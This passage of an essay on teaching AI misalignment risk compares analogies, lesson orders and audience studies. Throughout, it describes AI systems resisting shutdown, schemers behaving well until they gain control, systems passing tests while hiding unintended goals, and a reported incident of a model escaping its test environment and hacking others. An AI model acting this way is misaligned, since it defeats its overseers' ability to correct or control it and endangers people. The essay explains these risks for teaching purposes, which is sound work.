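A bridge for Nadia, the hotel manager, might start with a satnav that finds another route when a road is closed. She won't suppose that it minds the closure. The next case could be a program that schedules the hotel's laundry and has a note that its computer will be off on Wednesday, so it moves Wednesday's washing to Tuesday. The program is planning around its own shutdown, still without any feelings. The last case is a more capable system that could also cancel the shutdown. Nadia might object that nobody would give a laundry program the power to do that, which would be a fair challenge to step 4 and a sign that she had understood step 3. This sequence is invented, and it might not work as well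 as the springs and tables.

Analogies don't always teach better than plain explanation. In four experiments, Donnelly and McDaniel (*Use of Analogy in Learning Scientific Concepts*) found that students answered basic questions most accurately after a literal explanation, but did better with an analogy on questions that required them to make inferences. *The Use of Analogies in Learning Scientific Concepts in Psychology* describes two earlier studies. One found no difference on inference questions. In the other, analogies did not necessarily lead students to draw more inferences, but didn't lead them to draw more false ones either. If Donnelly and McDaniel's result holds for AI, a teacher should define misalignment in plain words and save analogies for showing how the reasoning works.

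### Errors that outlast the lesson

An analogy that helps a beginner can hold back the same person later. Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988), in *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, traced several common mistakes among medical students to analogies, including the comparison of blood vessels with household plumbing. In rigid pipes under steady pressure, the main opposition to flow is resistance, which depends mostly on the pipe's width. In the body, the stretching of blood vessels and the beating of the heart add other kinds of opposition. The students knew that blood vessels stretch, but they often explained the effect as a change in width, which the plumbing analogy already covered.

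The same could happen with AI. Colin, the lift repairer, knows that an AI system is not an ape, but after hearing the comparison he might still explain its pursuit of resources as a kind of appetite.

Spiro and colleagues found such mistakes even when teachers and textbooks had stressed the limits of an analogy. They concluded that warnings are not enough and proposed correcting each analogy with another. For example, teachers often compare the parts of a muscle fibre that produce force to a rowing crew. The comparison shows the oar-like structures well, but it wrongly suggests that they all pull in unison and leaves out the limit on how far a fibre can stretch. Spiro and colleagues added a boat whose coxswain calls on different rowers at different moments, and a woven finger trap, which can stretch only so far. Students keep the useful part of each analogy and discard the rest.

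Spiro and colleagues had better evidence that analogies mislead students than that their method helps. In 1988 they had not completed formal tests of the method, and said only that it worked well in informal use. Their evidence that analogies mislead also has a weakness, because the mistakes came up in interviews designed mainly to study other things. There was no comparison group taught without the plumbing analogy, so it's hard to know how many students would have found blood flow confusing anyway.

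Gray and Holyoak (2021) are more relaxed about imperfect analogies. They use the example of comparing a cell to a restaurant kitchen, although kitchens don't divide as cells do. They argue that the comparison is still valuable if the instructor recognises where it fails, since it draws attention to the most important relations and leaves out distracting detail. The two positions are compatible if beginners get the kitchen analogy and students who need to know more get a second one.

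### Humans and other apes

Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet their future depends largely on what people do with the forests. People gained this power without setting out to harm chimpanzees, and chimpanzees can't take it back. The comparison is meant to teach step 4, that a sufficiently capable system could get its way against the wishes of less capable beings, and it also shows that indifference can do as much damage as malice.

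But chimpanzees did not build people, choose what people learned, or test them before releasing them. Grace's point about shared knowledge also applies, since one person alone in a forest has little power over a troop of chimpanzees.

The comparison encourages people to think of AI as a rival species with an inherited drive to spread and dominate. Tomás, who expects AI to take revenge, would easily accept it for that reason. The comparison also doesn't explain why an AI system would have goals that conflict with ours. People protect some chimpanzees in reserves, so an optimist could use the same analogy to argue that AI will look after us.

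### The paperclip maximiser

In a thought experiment made famous by Nick Bostrom, a very capable AI has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It prevents people from switching it off, because that would mean fewer paperclips, and then converts everything it can reach into paperclips or machinery for making them. The story covers steps 2 and 3. The AI's goal is deliberately silly. Nobody can think paperclips are evil, so the danger has to come from a very capable AI pursuing a goal that takes no account of people.

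Strictly speaking, the paperclip maximiser is an invented case rather than an analogy, since it is already about an AI. The newcomer still has to decide which parts apply to real systems. The exact goal doesn't apply, and the limitless pursuit of one quantity may not either. That pursuit puts the maximiser at the far end of Grace's spectrum, a long way from the thermostat, and Ingrid, the economist, could reasonably ask why anyone would build one. The story also leaves out step 1, so someone who knows only the story may conclude that the remedy is to give more sensible instructions.

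Another common response is that a system clever enough to take over the world would know its owner didn't want that many paperclips. It would, but according to the orthogonality thesis, knowing this needn't change its goal. People who miss this point think the argument is about stupid, literal-minded machines. The argument then seems wrong to them, because the chatbots they use every day can work out what badly worded requests mean.

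### The child who inherits a company

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, asks readers to imagine being eight years old and inheriting a trillion-dollar company, with no trusted adult to ask for advice. The child must hire someone to run the company, and three kinds of applicant can all do well in the interview. "Saints" want what is best for the child. "Sycophants" want the child's approval and will follow instructions regardless of the consequences. "Schemers" want the company for themselves and behave well until they have it.

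The analogy of a child choosing among candidates teaches the hardest part of step 1, that developers can check a system's behaviour but can't reliably identify the goal behind it. The child's position closely matches the developers', since both know less than the candidates and choose on performance. The analogy also bears on step 5, because by the time the child is old enough to recognise a bad choice, it may be too late to correct it.

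Hiring differs from training because the applicants had their motives before they applied, while training forms whatever motives an AI system has. Unlike the child, developers can also alter a system and retest it many times, run copies of it in different situations, and study its internal workings, although they can't yet read its goals reliably. An optimist would say these differences make the problem manageable, while a pessimist would say the developers' tools won't be good enough once the system knows more than they do.

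A newcomer who takes the schemer too literally will imagine a dishonest person already inside the machine, waiting to get out. The sycophant helps correct this, because that applicant could ruin the company without plotting anything.

### Nuclear weapons

Speakers use the comparison with nuclear weapons to convey the size of the possible catastrophe and to explain why rivals might race to build something that endangers them all. It can also show that rivals sometimes agree on limits. The comparison doesn't explain any of the first three steps.

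A nuclear bomb has no goals and can't copy itself. Someone has to decide to use it, and it needs rare materials that inspectors can look for. Someone who hears AI compared only to nuclear weapons will probably conclude that the danger is a person using AI with bad intentions. That danger is real, but it isn't misalignment. The comparison also leads people to rank the two threats, as many did when they rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement because nuclear war seemed worse.

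### Evolution and human desires

The evolution analogy is the most disputed of the five. Like Cotra's story, it is meant to teach step 1, but it concerns how unintended goals arise rather than how hard they are to detect. Natural selection favoured traits that left more descendants, and it produced people who want sweet food, sex and the respect of their neighbours. Those desires once tended to lead to surviving children. Contraception now lets people have sex without having children, and few of them feel that they have failed.

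| Evolution | Training an AI system |
|---|---|
| Natural selection preserves some genes and eliminates others. | A training program adjusts the numbers that make up the system. |
| What counts is how many descendants an animal leaves. | What counts is how well the system scores on the developers' tasks. |
| Desires for food, sex and status tend to produce descendants. | Several different goals could produce the same high scores. |
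| People end up with those desires rather than a wish to spread their genes. | The system may end up with a goal its developers did not intend. |
| Conditions change, and people invent contraception. | Conditions change, and the system meets situations unlike its training. |
| People follow their desires and have fewer children. | The system follows its goal and does something its developers do not want. |

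The table leaves out that evolution has no intentions. People who took up contraception weren't going against anyone's plan, whereas developers want a particular result and can change the training when they don't get it.

Quintin Pope makes a deeper objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. In the table, "people" are a single system that evolution trained in one environment and then released into another. Pope argues that evolution works on two levels. Genes build a brain, and the brain then learns throughout its life. A prehistoric hunter and a modern office worker may have very similar genes, but they learned from different experiences, so Pope counts them as two separate "training runs". Their different behavior is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show how one trained system will behave when its circumstances change. Pope thinks learning within a human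 lifetime is a much more informative comparison.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that if people's values depend so heavily on the details of what they learn, then an AI system's goals will depend on the details of its training, which developers keep changing as they build more capable systems. He did not see why this should reassure anyone. Pope commented on the *Response* that he found the worry baffling, since a system's goals could hardly come from anything but its training. They agree, then, that training determines the goals, but the analogy can't settle whether developers control training well enough to get the goals they want.

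Mowshowitz also argued that if people had turned out to care mainly about spreading their genes, everyone would have found that reassuring about AI, so the opposite result should be at least slightly worrying. Pope answered that evolution's two levels would have produced the result seen in humans whether or not AI training has any similar tendency.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that training processes in general tend to produce unintended goals. If the human result had a 90% chance of happening with such a tendency and a 30% chance without it, their estimate should rise to 75%, because 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. If the chances were 95% and 90%, their estimate should rise only to about 51%. Pope thinks the second pair is closer to the truth.

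Most of Pope's article concerns another use of the analogy. Some people expect a "sharp left turn", in which AI suddenly becomes much more generally capable and the methods that kept it aligned stop working. They point out that human abilities grew enormously in a very short time by evolution's standards. Pope attributes this to culture. A brain that updates itself twice a second does so about 1.2 billion times in 20 years, but before culture almost all of that learning died with its owner. Even if people passed on only one part in 10,000, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers don't throw away learning on that scale, so Pope doesn't expect a similar leap. Mowshowitz replies that AI systems that help to train their successors would be doing something much like what humans did through culture. Pope's explanation of the human leap is also uncertain, since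 young animals learn by copying their parents too, and culture may have mattered for reasons other than the amount of learning it preserved.

Pope illustrated the objection with his own analogy of a car company run by insane space clowns who use landmines as hubcaps. He said other carmakers could learn nothing from its exploding cars. Mowshowitz answered that if such a company had come to dominate the market, that would be well worth knowing about carmakers. Pope then had to explain that two things can look alike without sharing the causes that matter, and by then they were arguing about the analogy instead of AI.

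The evolution analogy shows that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that cares about another, but it can't show how often this happens or how likely it is with AI. It could also mislead someone like Nadia. Evolution is best known for giving animals a survival instinct, so she may repeat the mistake she made after her first lecture and conclude that AI will evolve one too, and that engineers should leave it out.

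### Should teachers avoid analogies?

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* collects comparisons for people who explain AI risk, but refers readers to Matthew Barnett on how analogies can mislead when people treat them as evidence. Barnett dislikes most of the analogies he has seen. People sometimes compare training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and tear off its keeper's face as an adult. Barnett asks why they chose a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. Both are animals raised by people, and the comparisons differ mainly in that one is frightening. The chimpanzee comparison shows that a good upbringing could fail, but anyone who claims that AI is *more like* the chimpanzee needs a reason, and that reason would be the argument, rather than the analogy.

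Barnett accepts analogies as a way to explain an unfamiliar idea. He says that people who want to use them as evidence would have to look for all the relevant cases, including reassuring ones, and see how often things went wrong. He pictures future AI systems learning from human culture, filling roles that people designed for them, and facing constant inspection.

Defenders reply that his picture is also a comparison, between the future and recent trends. Nobody has a theory of future AI detailed enough to replace all such comparisons, and most people need something concrete to think about. One suggestion is to present two rival analogies and explain which is closer and why. A class could discuss what would make an AI system turn out like the retriever or like the chimpanzee, which would soon lead to training data and testing.

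Barnett is right that analogies are weak evidence about AI, but his critics are right that they help in teaching. For example, *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* includes the argument that governments should regulate AI as they regulate cigarettes, because AI might also do more harm than good. Someone could fully understand this argument and still deny that AI resembles cigarettes in the way that matters.

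Reassuring analogies need the same scrutiny. Critics have called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together by probability without reference to meaning. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) accepts that this describes what developers train the models to do, but points out that most people who have used ChatGPT can see that it does much more than parrot its training data. Calling AI "only a parrot", like calling it a chimpanzee, treats one similarity as a complete description.

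The choice of analogy can affect laws as well as opinions. LawAI's *AI is Like…*, by Matthijs Maas, surveys 55 analogies for AI and cases in which the choice influenced internet policy and, more recently, AI law. A politician who thinks of AI as a weapon may look to treaties and export controls, while one who thinks of it as a consumer product may look to safety standards and lawsuits. Maas wants lawmakers to notice which analogy they are using and what it leaves out, not to give up analogies.

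### A pilot study with Cotra's analogy

In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, changing a few words that made AI sound human had little or no effect on opinion, but a whole story might have more. Noah Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, tested four short texts on 100 Americans, 25 per text. One was adapted from Cotra's story. The other three covered expert opinion; literal goals and instrumental convergence; and an imagined gradual loss of control. Most people took only a few minutes. They then said whether the text had changed their concern about catastrophic risks from AI, and Wilson scored the answers from −1 for "less concerned" to 3 for "much more concerned".

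| Text | Moderately or much more concerned | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of control | 68% | 1.88 |
| Expert opinion | 48% | 1.52 |
| Child who inherits a company | 52% | 1.36 |
| Literal goals and instrumental convergence | 40% | 1.24 |

Cotra's analogy came second on one measure and third on the other. Only two of its 25 readers said they were *much* more concerned, the fewest for any text. But if the four texts were equally effective, differences this large between their averages would still arise by chance about 18% of the time, so the order means little. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 52% and 40%, Wilson would have needed about 270 readers for each text.

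Wilson concludes that short texts can easily influence concern. The study is weak evidence even for that, because it had no control group and asked people to judge their own change. The question offered three answers for more concern and only one for less, which made it fairly clear what answer the researcher hoped for. Five of the 25 readers of each text were Wilson's friends and relatives.

The result is even weaker evidence about the analogy itself, because any part of the text could have changed people's minds. The text opened with the claim that superintelligent AI would be dangerous by default unless safety research caught up, then told the story, then explained in plain language how training resembles hiring. No one asked readers whether they now thought that AI systems are saints or schemers before training begins.

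A better experiment would give everyone the same plain explanation and vary only what came with it. One group would read an analogy, a second the same analogy with its limits stated, and a third two analogies chosen to correct each other, such as the paperclip maximiser for what a fixed goal can lead to and evolution for where an unintended goal might come from. A fourth would read extra plain explanation of the same length. The researchers would need several versions of each text so that one badly written version didn't determine the result.

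They should then test readers for the errors that each analogy tends to cause, and test them again a month later. For example, they could ask readers of the evolution text whether the argument requires an AI system to have a survival instinct. If Spiro and colleagues are right, adding the second analogy will help more than stating the limits of the first.

Testing Barnett's complaint would require two more groups, one reading the chimpanzee analogy and the other the golden retriever analogy, with the same facts about AI in both texts. If the chimpanzee group became more worried and the retriever group less worried, while both understood the argument equally well, the choice of animal would have changed readers' opinions without giving them better reasons for those opinions.

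## The order in which the ideas are taught

A teacher who has chosen good explanations and analogies still has to decide what to teach first. Nadia, the hotel manager, could first hear about AI systems that have already misbehaved, the reasoning about goals, or the possible end of humanity. She might understand the same facts differently depending on their order, because people use what they have just heard to interpret what comes next.

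### Missing steps

*Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses the example of a biologist defending evolution to explain why experts so often fail to get through to other people. The biologist can tell a physicist that evolution is the simplest explanation, because physicists learn early how much simplicity counts for. Someone without that training may find the remark only mildly interesting. The biologist then decides that the listener is an idiot, and the listener decides that the biologist is arrogant. Inferential distance is the number of steps or concepts a person still needs before they can follow a point (LessWrong, *Inferential Distance*).

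Yudkowsky thinks explainers usually go back one step in their reasoning when they need to go back two or more. He traces the habit to prehistoric bands of at most 200 people, who shared nearly all their knowledge and seldom had to explain a concept. That history is speculation, but his advice doesn't depend on it. He says an argument should start from something the audience already accepts, and each statement should rest on earlier ones. If a teacher tells Nadia that an AI system might resist shutdown before explaining why a machine would have a reason to, Nadia can't tell the claim from a crazy one.

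The idea is easy to misuse. Ingrid, the economist, has followed every step and still objects, so going back to earlier steps won't help her. Yudkowsky warns against hinting to listeners that they are a dozen steps behind, because they will find it condescending.

### Too many ideas at once

Filling in missing steps gives the learner more to keep in mind. The psychologist John Sweller based cognitive load theory on the observation that people can think about only a few new things at a time. The load depends on how many pieces a learner has to consider together, which Sweller calls element interactivity. A student can learn foreign words one by one, however many there are. Step 4 of the misalignment argument is harder because Nadia has to combine an unintended goal, a reason to resist and enough ability to succeed. Someone who already knows the first three steps well can treat them almost as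 a single idea.

Cognitive load theorists recommend explaining things to beginners before asking them to solve problems. *Instruction consisting of a rule and set of examples and nonexamples* describes the reasoning behind this advice and a weakness in it. Researchers assume that load has fallen when they see people learning better or faster, so their argument is circular if they then say that people learned better because the load fell.

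### Trying before the explanation

Manu Kapur, who studies learning at ETH Zurich, recommends letting students attempt a problem before teaching them how to solve it, an approach he calls productive failure. *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) describes his experiment with 133 ninth-grade students in Singapore who had not yet learned about standard deviation, a measure of how spread out a set of numbers is. Some of them worked in groups for 40 minutes, trying to invent a formula to show which of three footballers had scored most consistently over 20 seasons. The groups made about six attempts each, and none found the standard formula. Their teacher then compared the attempts and explained the formula. The other students heard the explanation first and worked on the footballer problem afterwards.

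On a test the next day, the students who had struggled first did better on questions about why the formula works and on unfamiliar kinds of problems. They were no worse at calculating. Kapur used existing classes, so the two groups may have differed from the start, although the same teacher taught both.

*When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies. Students who tried problems before hearing the explanation scored an average of 0.36 standard deviations higher than those who heard the explanation first (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who tried first did better than about 64% of those who heard the explanation first. The advantage reached 0.58 standard deviations in studies that closely followed Kapur's design.

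Kapur is the method's main advocate, but he and Roll acknowledge its limits. Trying first doesn't make students more fluent at calculation. It works less well with younger children and for general skills not tied to a subject, and there is little evidence from outside science and mathematics. It can also fail within mathematics. Loibl and Leuders (2025), in *Can failure be made productive also in Bayesian reasoning?*, taught 75 students how to revise a probability given new evidence and found that the order made no difference. They think the students recalled what they already knew about probability without exploring the problem or noticing what they didn't know.

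The right order may depend on how much the learner already knows. In *Instructional sequences in science teaching*, Zhang and Sweller (2024) randomly assigned 85 middle school students to carry out an investigation either before or after an explanation. Students who knew less did better with the explanation first, while those who knew more did better with the investigation first. This is one small study, but its result would explain why Kapur and Sweller can both cite successes.

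Nadia knows hotels well, so she could try a problem about them before anyone explains step 1. Suppose her teacher asks her to choose one number to train a booking system on, so that guests end up happy. She suggests review scores, then realises that the system could raise them by inviting reviews only from guests who hadn't complained. She tries repeat bookings, which the system could increase with ruinous discounts. Kapur and Roll want students to be able to judge their own attempts like this, without waiting for the teacher. A similar exercise for step 3 would be harder to design. Nadia could invent a safe off switch for a very capable system, but she couldn't tell from her own experience whether it had failed.

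### Four introductions

People who write courses and books about AI risk have to settle on an order, and four well-known introductions differ considerably.

| Introduction | Observed failures | General argument | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, *AGI Strategy* (September 2026) | Unit 1 | Unit 3 | Unit 3 |
| Hendrycks's textbook (2024) | Examples in several chapters | Outline in chapter 1, detail in chapter 3 | Chapter 1 |
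| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | Illustrations within the argument | Part 1 | The title, then a story in part 2 |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Mostly imagined, throughout the story | Notes alongside the story | One of two endings |

BlueDot Impact is a London non-profit that runs free courses on AI safety. An earlier version of its strategy course, online in March 2026, opened by asking people to imagine a better future. By late September, the course, *AGI Strategy*, opened with a unit on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-like abilities. That unit included a session on the Hugging Face incident of that summer, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. The second unit explained what drives AI progress, and the third covered loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse. Objections came in the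 fourth, after several sessions on strategy. The research on two-sided messages gives some reason to answer objections sooner, as they arise.

BlueDot Impact recommends taking this strategy course before its technical one, which builds on the context it provides. In its course description, BlueDot Impact doesn't explain the order of the units, but it does say the course is for people who have read some essays and doubt that AI companies have a serious plan. It also rejects more than half of applicants. Most participants have therefore probably accepted much of the argument before unit 1, so we would learn little about how to teach Nadia even if this order produced excellent results. BlueDot Impact also has a two-hour course for people with no background, which starts with what AI can do today.

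*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, begins with a survey of catastrophic risks. It covers malicious use, competition between developers, accidents within organisations and finally "rogue AIs", which includes misalignment. The next chapter explains machine learning, so students see how misalignment fits among other dangers before they learn much about training, the basis of step 1. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group run by MAIA, a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reverses this order. It starts with neural networks, then covers trends in AI, and only then misalignment.

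Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put their conclusion in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They then argue in roughly the order of the five steps, explaining how developers "grow" AI, how it could come to want things, and why people would lose a conflict with it. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish "easy calls" from "hard calls" about the future. Anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt, but nobody can predict where each molecule will go. They regard extinction as the easy call and the route to it as the hard one, so they make their case first and leave the story of an extinction to part 2, where they present it as only one possible route.

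*AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, uses a story from the beginning, following an imaginary company month by month until the plot splits into two endings, in one of which nearly everyone dies. The writers say that claims about the future are often vague, and that they wanted to be as concrete as possible even though this meant describing one future among many. The detail makes the steps easier to picture, but it also gives readers dates to check, and some may reject the whole argument when a date passes without the predicted event.

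### Readings that machine learning researchers liked

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, gave introductory readings and talks to about 28 researchers picked at random from people with papers at leading machine learning conferences. Each researcher rated eight of the readings from 1 to 7 for how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

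A series of posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ranked highest. Ajeya Cotra's essay, which contains the story of the child who inherits a company, was near the bottom, and a talk on power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith came last. In written comments, researchers often asked to hear from people in their own field and see experimental evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear. Gates and Burns point out that the materials popular with people already concerned about AI may not suit researchers who aren't.

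The ranking can't tell a teacher which reading to assign first, because everyone had the same order:

1. Short overviews by Stuart Russell and Sam Bowman
2. Steinhardt's posts
3. Carlsmith's talk
4. Cotra's essay
5. A talk on research directions by Paul Christiano
6. Gates's own talk about interviewing AI researchers
7. Common misconceptions, by John Schulman

That adds up to about three and a half hours of material. The three that people liked least came one after another in the middle, so tiredness could have lowered their ratings. Carlsmith's talk may also have been rated lower because it followed the favourite. Or the researchers may have thought these three were worse. We can't tell from the order which explanation is right. The gaps between the highest ratings are also small. Steinhardt's posts averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates's talk 5.4, and one reader calculated that a gap of that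 size would arise by chance about 29% of the time.

Several readers objected that Steinhardt's posts barely mention existential risk. Researchers may have liked the posts because they contained little to dispute, in which case the ratings don't measure how well the posts explain misalignment. One reader said that an article unrelated to AI risk could have won. Similarly, in AI Impacts' poll, people found the decoy argument about music among the most compelling.

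### Engineering and philosophy

Steinhardt's posts follow their own order, which may help explain their success. *More Is Different for AI* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes two approaches to the dangers of future AI. People who take the Engineering approach study existing systems and look for problems that are already serious or likely to get worse. People who take the Philosophy approach think about very advanced systems and use thought experiments, such as the paperclip maximiser, that no current system could act out.

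Engineers and philosophers both expect misaligned objectives to be a growing problem. Engineers cite cases such as Facebook's recommender system, and philosophers cite general arguments like Bostrom's in *Superintelligence*. They disagree about how bad the problem could get and what to do about it. An engineer might spend years making self-driving cars cope with unfamiliar roads. A philosopher would expect more data to fix that, and would worry instead about situations for which people could never provide data.

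Steinhardt started out mostly on the engineers' side and puts the typical machine learning researcher's sympathy for Philosophy at about 0%. The series therefore opens with a claim engineers can check, that machine learning systems have repeatedly changed in kind, not just in degree, as developers made them larger. If that continues, future systems will differ from today's in ways that engineers can't discover by studying today's systems, so engineers have reason, by their own standards, to take thought experiments seriously. After making this case, Steinhardt argues that future systems will fail in strange ways. In a later post, Steinhardt tells philosophers that they underestimate how much experiments on current systems reveal about future ones.

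Gates and Burns assigned the introduction and the first three posts, which leave out that correction. People who complained about philosophy therefore gave their highest marks to a defence of thought experiments. They may have accepted it because it started from facts about their own field. They may also have trusted it because Steinhardt belongs to that field and the readings were not anonymous. One reader suggested repeating the study with the names swapped, which would separate these explanations.

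### From jobs to extinction

Engagious, an American firm that tests political messages, built its script in a similar way for the general public. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers focus groups held in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to show how they are reacting. The script that Engagious recommends has four parts:

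1. Current problems, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. Emerging problems, with the Hugging Face incident as the example.
3. Future problems: people causing a catastrophe with AI, people using AI to control others, and AI threatening humanity by itself.
4. Government action, such as testing AI systems for risks and requiring a "kill switch".

In July, Engagious supported the warning about catastrophe by pointing out that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, were worried. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. More about the Hugging Face incident came to light before the August groups, so Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of what the model had done. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Talk of future dangers no longer struck them as scaremongering.

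This suggests that a real event can do more than famous names to make a catastrophe seem possible. But two or three weeks of news had passed between the rounds, and Engagious had made other changes, such as admitting in the script that the danger sounded like science fiction. Engagious had also assumed from the start that current problems should come first, and no group heard the parts in another order, so the August script might have worked just as well with the incident at the beginning.

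The script also leaves out the reasoning in steps 2 and 3. A listener learns that a model escaped and that AI might one day threaten humanity, but not why a system without malice would do either. After hearing about the incident, participants mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and other films. A film can help people imagine losing control of a machine, but it can also lead them to expect an angry machine, as Tomás does. The omission didn't matter for Engagious's purpose, which was to test support for regulation, because participants in the first round backed the proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

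Field, who surveyed the AI experts, instead recommends that communicators start with concepts such as instrumental convergence. That advice rests on a weak correlation between knowing the terms and being concerned. Field randomised which text people read, but not the order of its parts. Neither Gates and Burns nor Engagious randomised the order of the same content, so their results are at most a source of ideas about where to begin.

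### Which steps depend on which

The structure of the misalignment argument rules out some orders before anyone runs an experiment.

| Step | What a newcomer needs first |
|---|---|
| 1. Training can produce unintended goals | A rough idea of how developers train AI |
| 2. Capability does not settle goals | The idea of pursuing a goal without feelings |
| 3. Many goals give reason to stay on and gain resources | The idea of pursuing a goal without feelings |
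| 4. A capable system could act on those reasons, against people's wishes | Steps 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5. Correction could fail | Steps 3 and 4 |

Steps 1, 2 and 3 don't depend on one another. Even a system with exactly the goal its makers intended would have a reason to stay switched on, so Nadia can understand step 3 without step 1. Of the 120 possible orders for the five steps, six fit the table. These start with the first three steps in any order, followed by 4 and then 5. If instrumental convergence is the closest thing here to a threshold concept, a teacher could reasonably take step 3 first and spend the most time on it.

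The table doesn't settle where to put real failures or the catastrophe itself. Examples can come before the explanation they illustrate, and a teacher can announce a conclusion before defending it. A lesson that begins with failures might go like this:

1. Real failures, such as a recommender that keeps people hooked and the OpenAI model that escaped
2. Unintended goals (step 1)
3. Why greater capability would not correct them (step 2)
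4. Reasons to stay on and gain resources (step 3)
5. Acting on those reasons and resisting correction (steps 4 and 5)
6. The possible catastrophe, even human extinction, and the disagreement over how likely it is

The teacher can begin with catastrophe by swapping the first and last items and leaving the middle unchanged. Nadia's first sentence is then that AI could cause human extinction. The recommender and the escaped model come at the end, as signs that parts of the argument already apply.

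### Where each order could mislead

After the lesson that starts with failures, Nadia might say, "So they had bugs, and somebody found them." All her examples are failures that people noticed, because nobody can give an example of one that went undetected. She could easily infer that people always notice misalignment in time, and miss the possibility that a system behaves well in testing because it understands its situation. A teacher can check for this error by asking her how engineers would distinguish a system that has the intended goal from one that only acts as if it does.

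The same opening could make her think the argument is about today's AI and reject it when the company fixes its recommender. If the escaped model is the most vivid thing she hears about, she may decide it longed for freedom.

Starting with catastrophe is more likely to mislead Colin, the lift repairer. When he hears that AI could kill everyone, he'll want to know why it would, and until somebody explains, he'll assume malice, the motive he knows from people. He may then hear the fourth item as an account of how a machine comes to fear death. Tomás already expects AI to take revenge, so he may take the opening as confirmation and pay less attention to the rest.

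Ingrid might do better if the lesson started with the catastrophe, because she'd know what each step was supposed to support and could ask whether it was strong enough. If the lesson ended with the catastrophe instead, she might accept four modest claims and then feel tricked when they turned out to lead to extinction.

A teacher could also present the catastrophe as a problem to solve, saying, "Some researchers think AI could kill everyone even if nobody wants it to. What would have to be true for that to happen?" Colin would probably answer that the AI would have to hate us, and the teacher would then know what to explain next. This method borrows from productive failure, but Kapur's students could see for themselves that a formula gave a silly answer, while Colin has no comparable way to see that hatred is unnecessary.

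### An experiment on order

These predictions are all guesses, but a fairly cheap experiment could test them. Researchers would write the six items as short passages that make sense in either position and randomly assign newcomers to one of the two orders. Before the reading, they would measure how much each person knew about AI, because the best order for Zhang and Sweller's students depended on how much they already knew.

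The main test would be comprehension, with questions about new cases, including some aimed at the predicted errors:

- "A system has passed every safety test. According to the argument, does this show that it has the intended goal?" People who started with failures should get this wrong more often.
- "According to the argument, would a system have to dislike people to do them harm?" People who started with catastrophe should get this wrong more often.

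The researchers would ask separately for probabilities and for how far people trusted the text, and would repeat the comprehension questions a month later.

If 50% of one group and 60% of the other answer a question correctly, the researchers need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the figures are 50% and 55%, they need nearly 1,600 in each group. The effect of order could well be this small, because everyone who finishes has read the same passages.

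Outside an experiment, many people stop reading before the end. Someone who stops after the first passage has read only that some AI systems misbehaved or only that AI could kill everyone, depending on the order. Half of the participants should therefore be free to leave at any time and still receive full payment. The researchers would record where they stopped and ask them the same questions as everyone else. A teacher who has a class for an hour can rely on the results from people who read everything, while a journalist should pay more attention to the results from those who left early.

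If each order produced its predicted error, teachers could choose an order based on what a newcomer already believes. If the orders worked about equally well in a study large enough to detect a useful difference, teachers could focus on improving the explanations instead of the order.

### Is it manipulation?

A teacher might use the results to choose the order that leaves the most people worried, rather than the one that leaves the fewest confused. Commenters on the forum LessWrong argued about this under *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*. One of them, Kaj, suggested introducing the subject in the least controversial way possible, so that the ideas fit what people already think and then start to imply things they hadn't considered. Another found this frightening and called the method "symmetric", meaning that it works equally well for true and false conclusions.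 On this view, people who want others to believe the truth should choose arguments because they are sound, not because they are convincing.

Kaj replied that nobody had proposed saying anything untrue. He would be happy for people who think AI is safe to use the same approach on him, starting with points that made sense to him and giving him time to consider what followed. If everyone did this, he expected the most truthful arguments to win. He thought it was better to suggest a topic and let people think than to try to move them to a conclusion all at once, because with time to think they might notice that the person who suggested it was wrong.

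He is willing to have it done to him, which is a good sign, but his prediction is optimistic. Truthful arguments win only if both sides have similar skill and people stay to hear both, and a campaign with more money can repeat its opening more often. The objection is also limited, because every lesson has some order, and shuffling the passages at random would only make them harder to follow. An order that helps Nadia understand step 3 before she needs it also helps her judge the argument, and reject it if she disagrees.

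The order in which ideas are taught becomes manipulative when it works by keeping people from judging the arguments. Engagious writes of tapping into current concerns and then using the credibility this earns to introduce catastrophic risks. If listeners accept a warning about extinction because the speaker was right about data centres, they have accepted it for a poor reason, since the two issues have almost no bearing on each other. The Hugging Face incident is different because the escape of a real model is some evidence about what AI systems can do. Opening with extinction is also manipulative if the teacher hopes that frightened people will examine the steps less closely.

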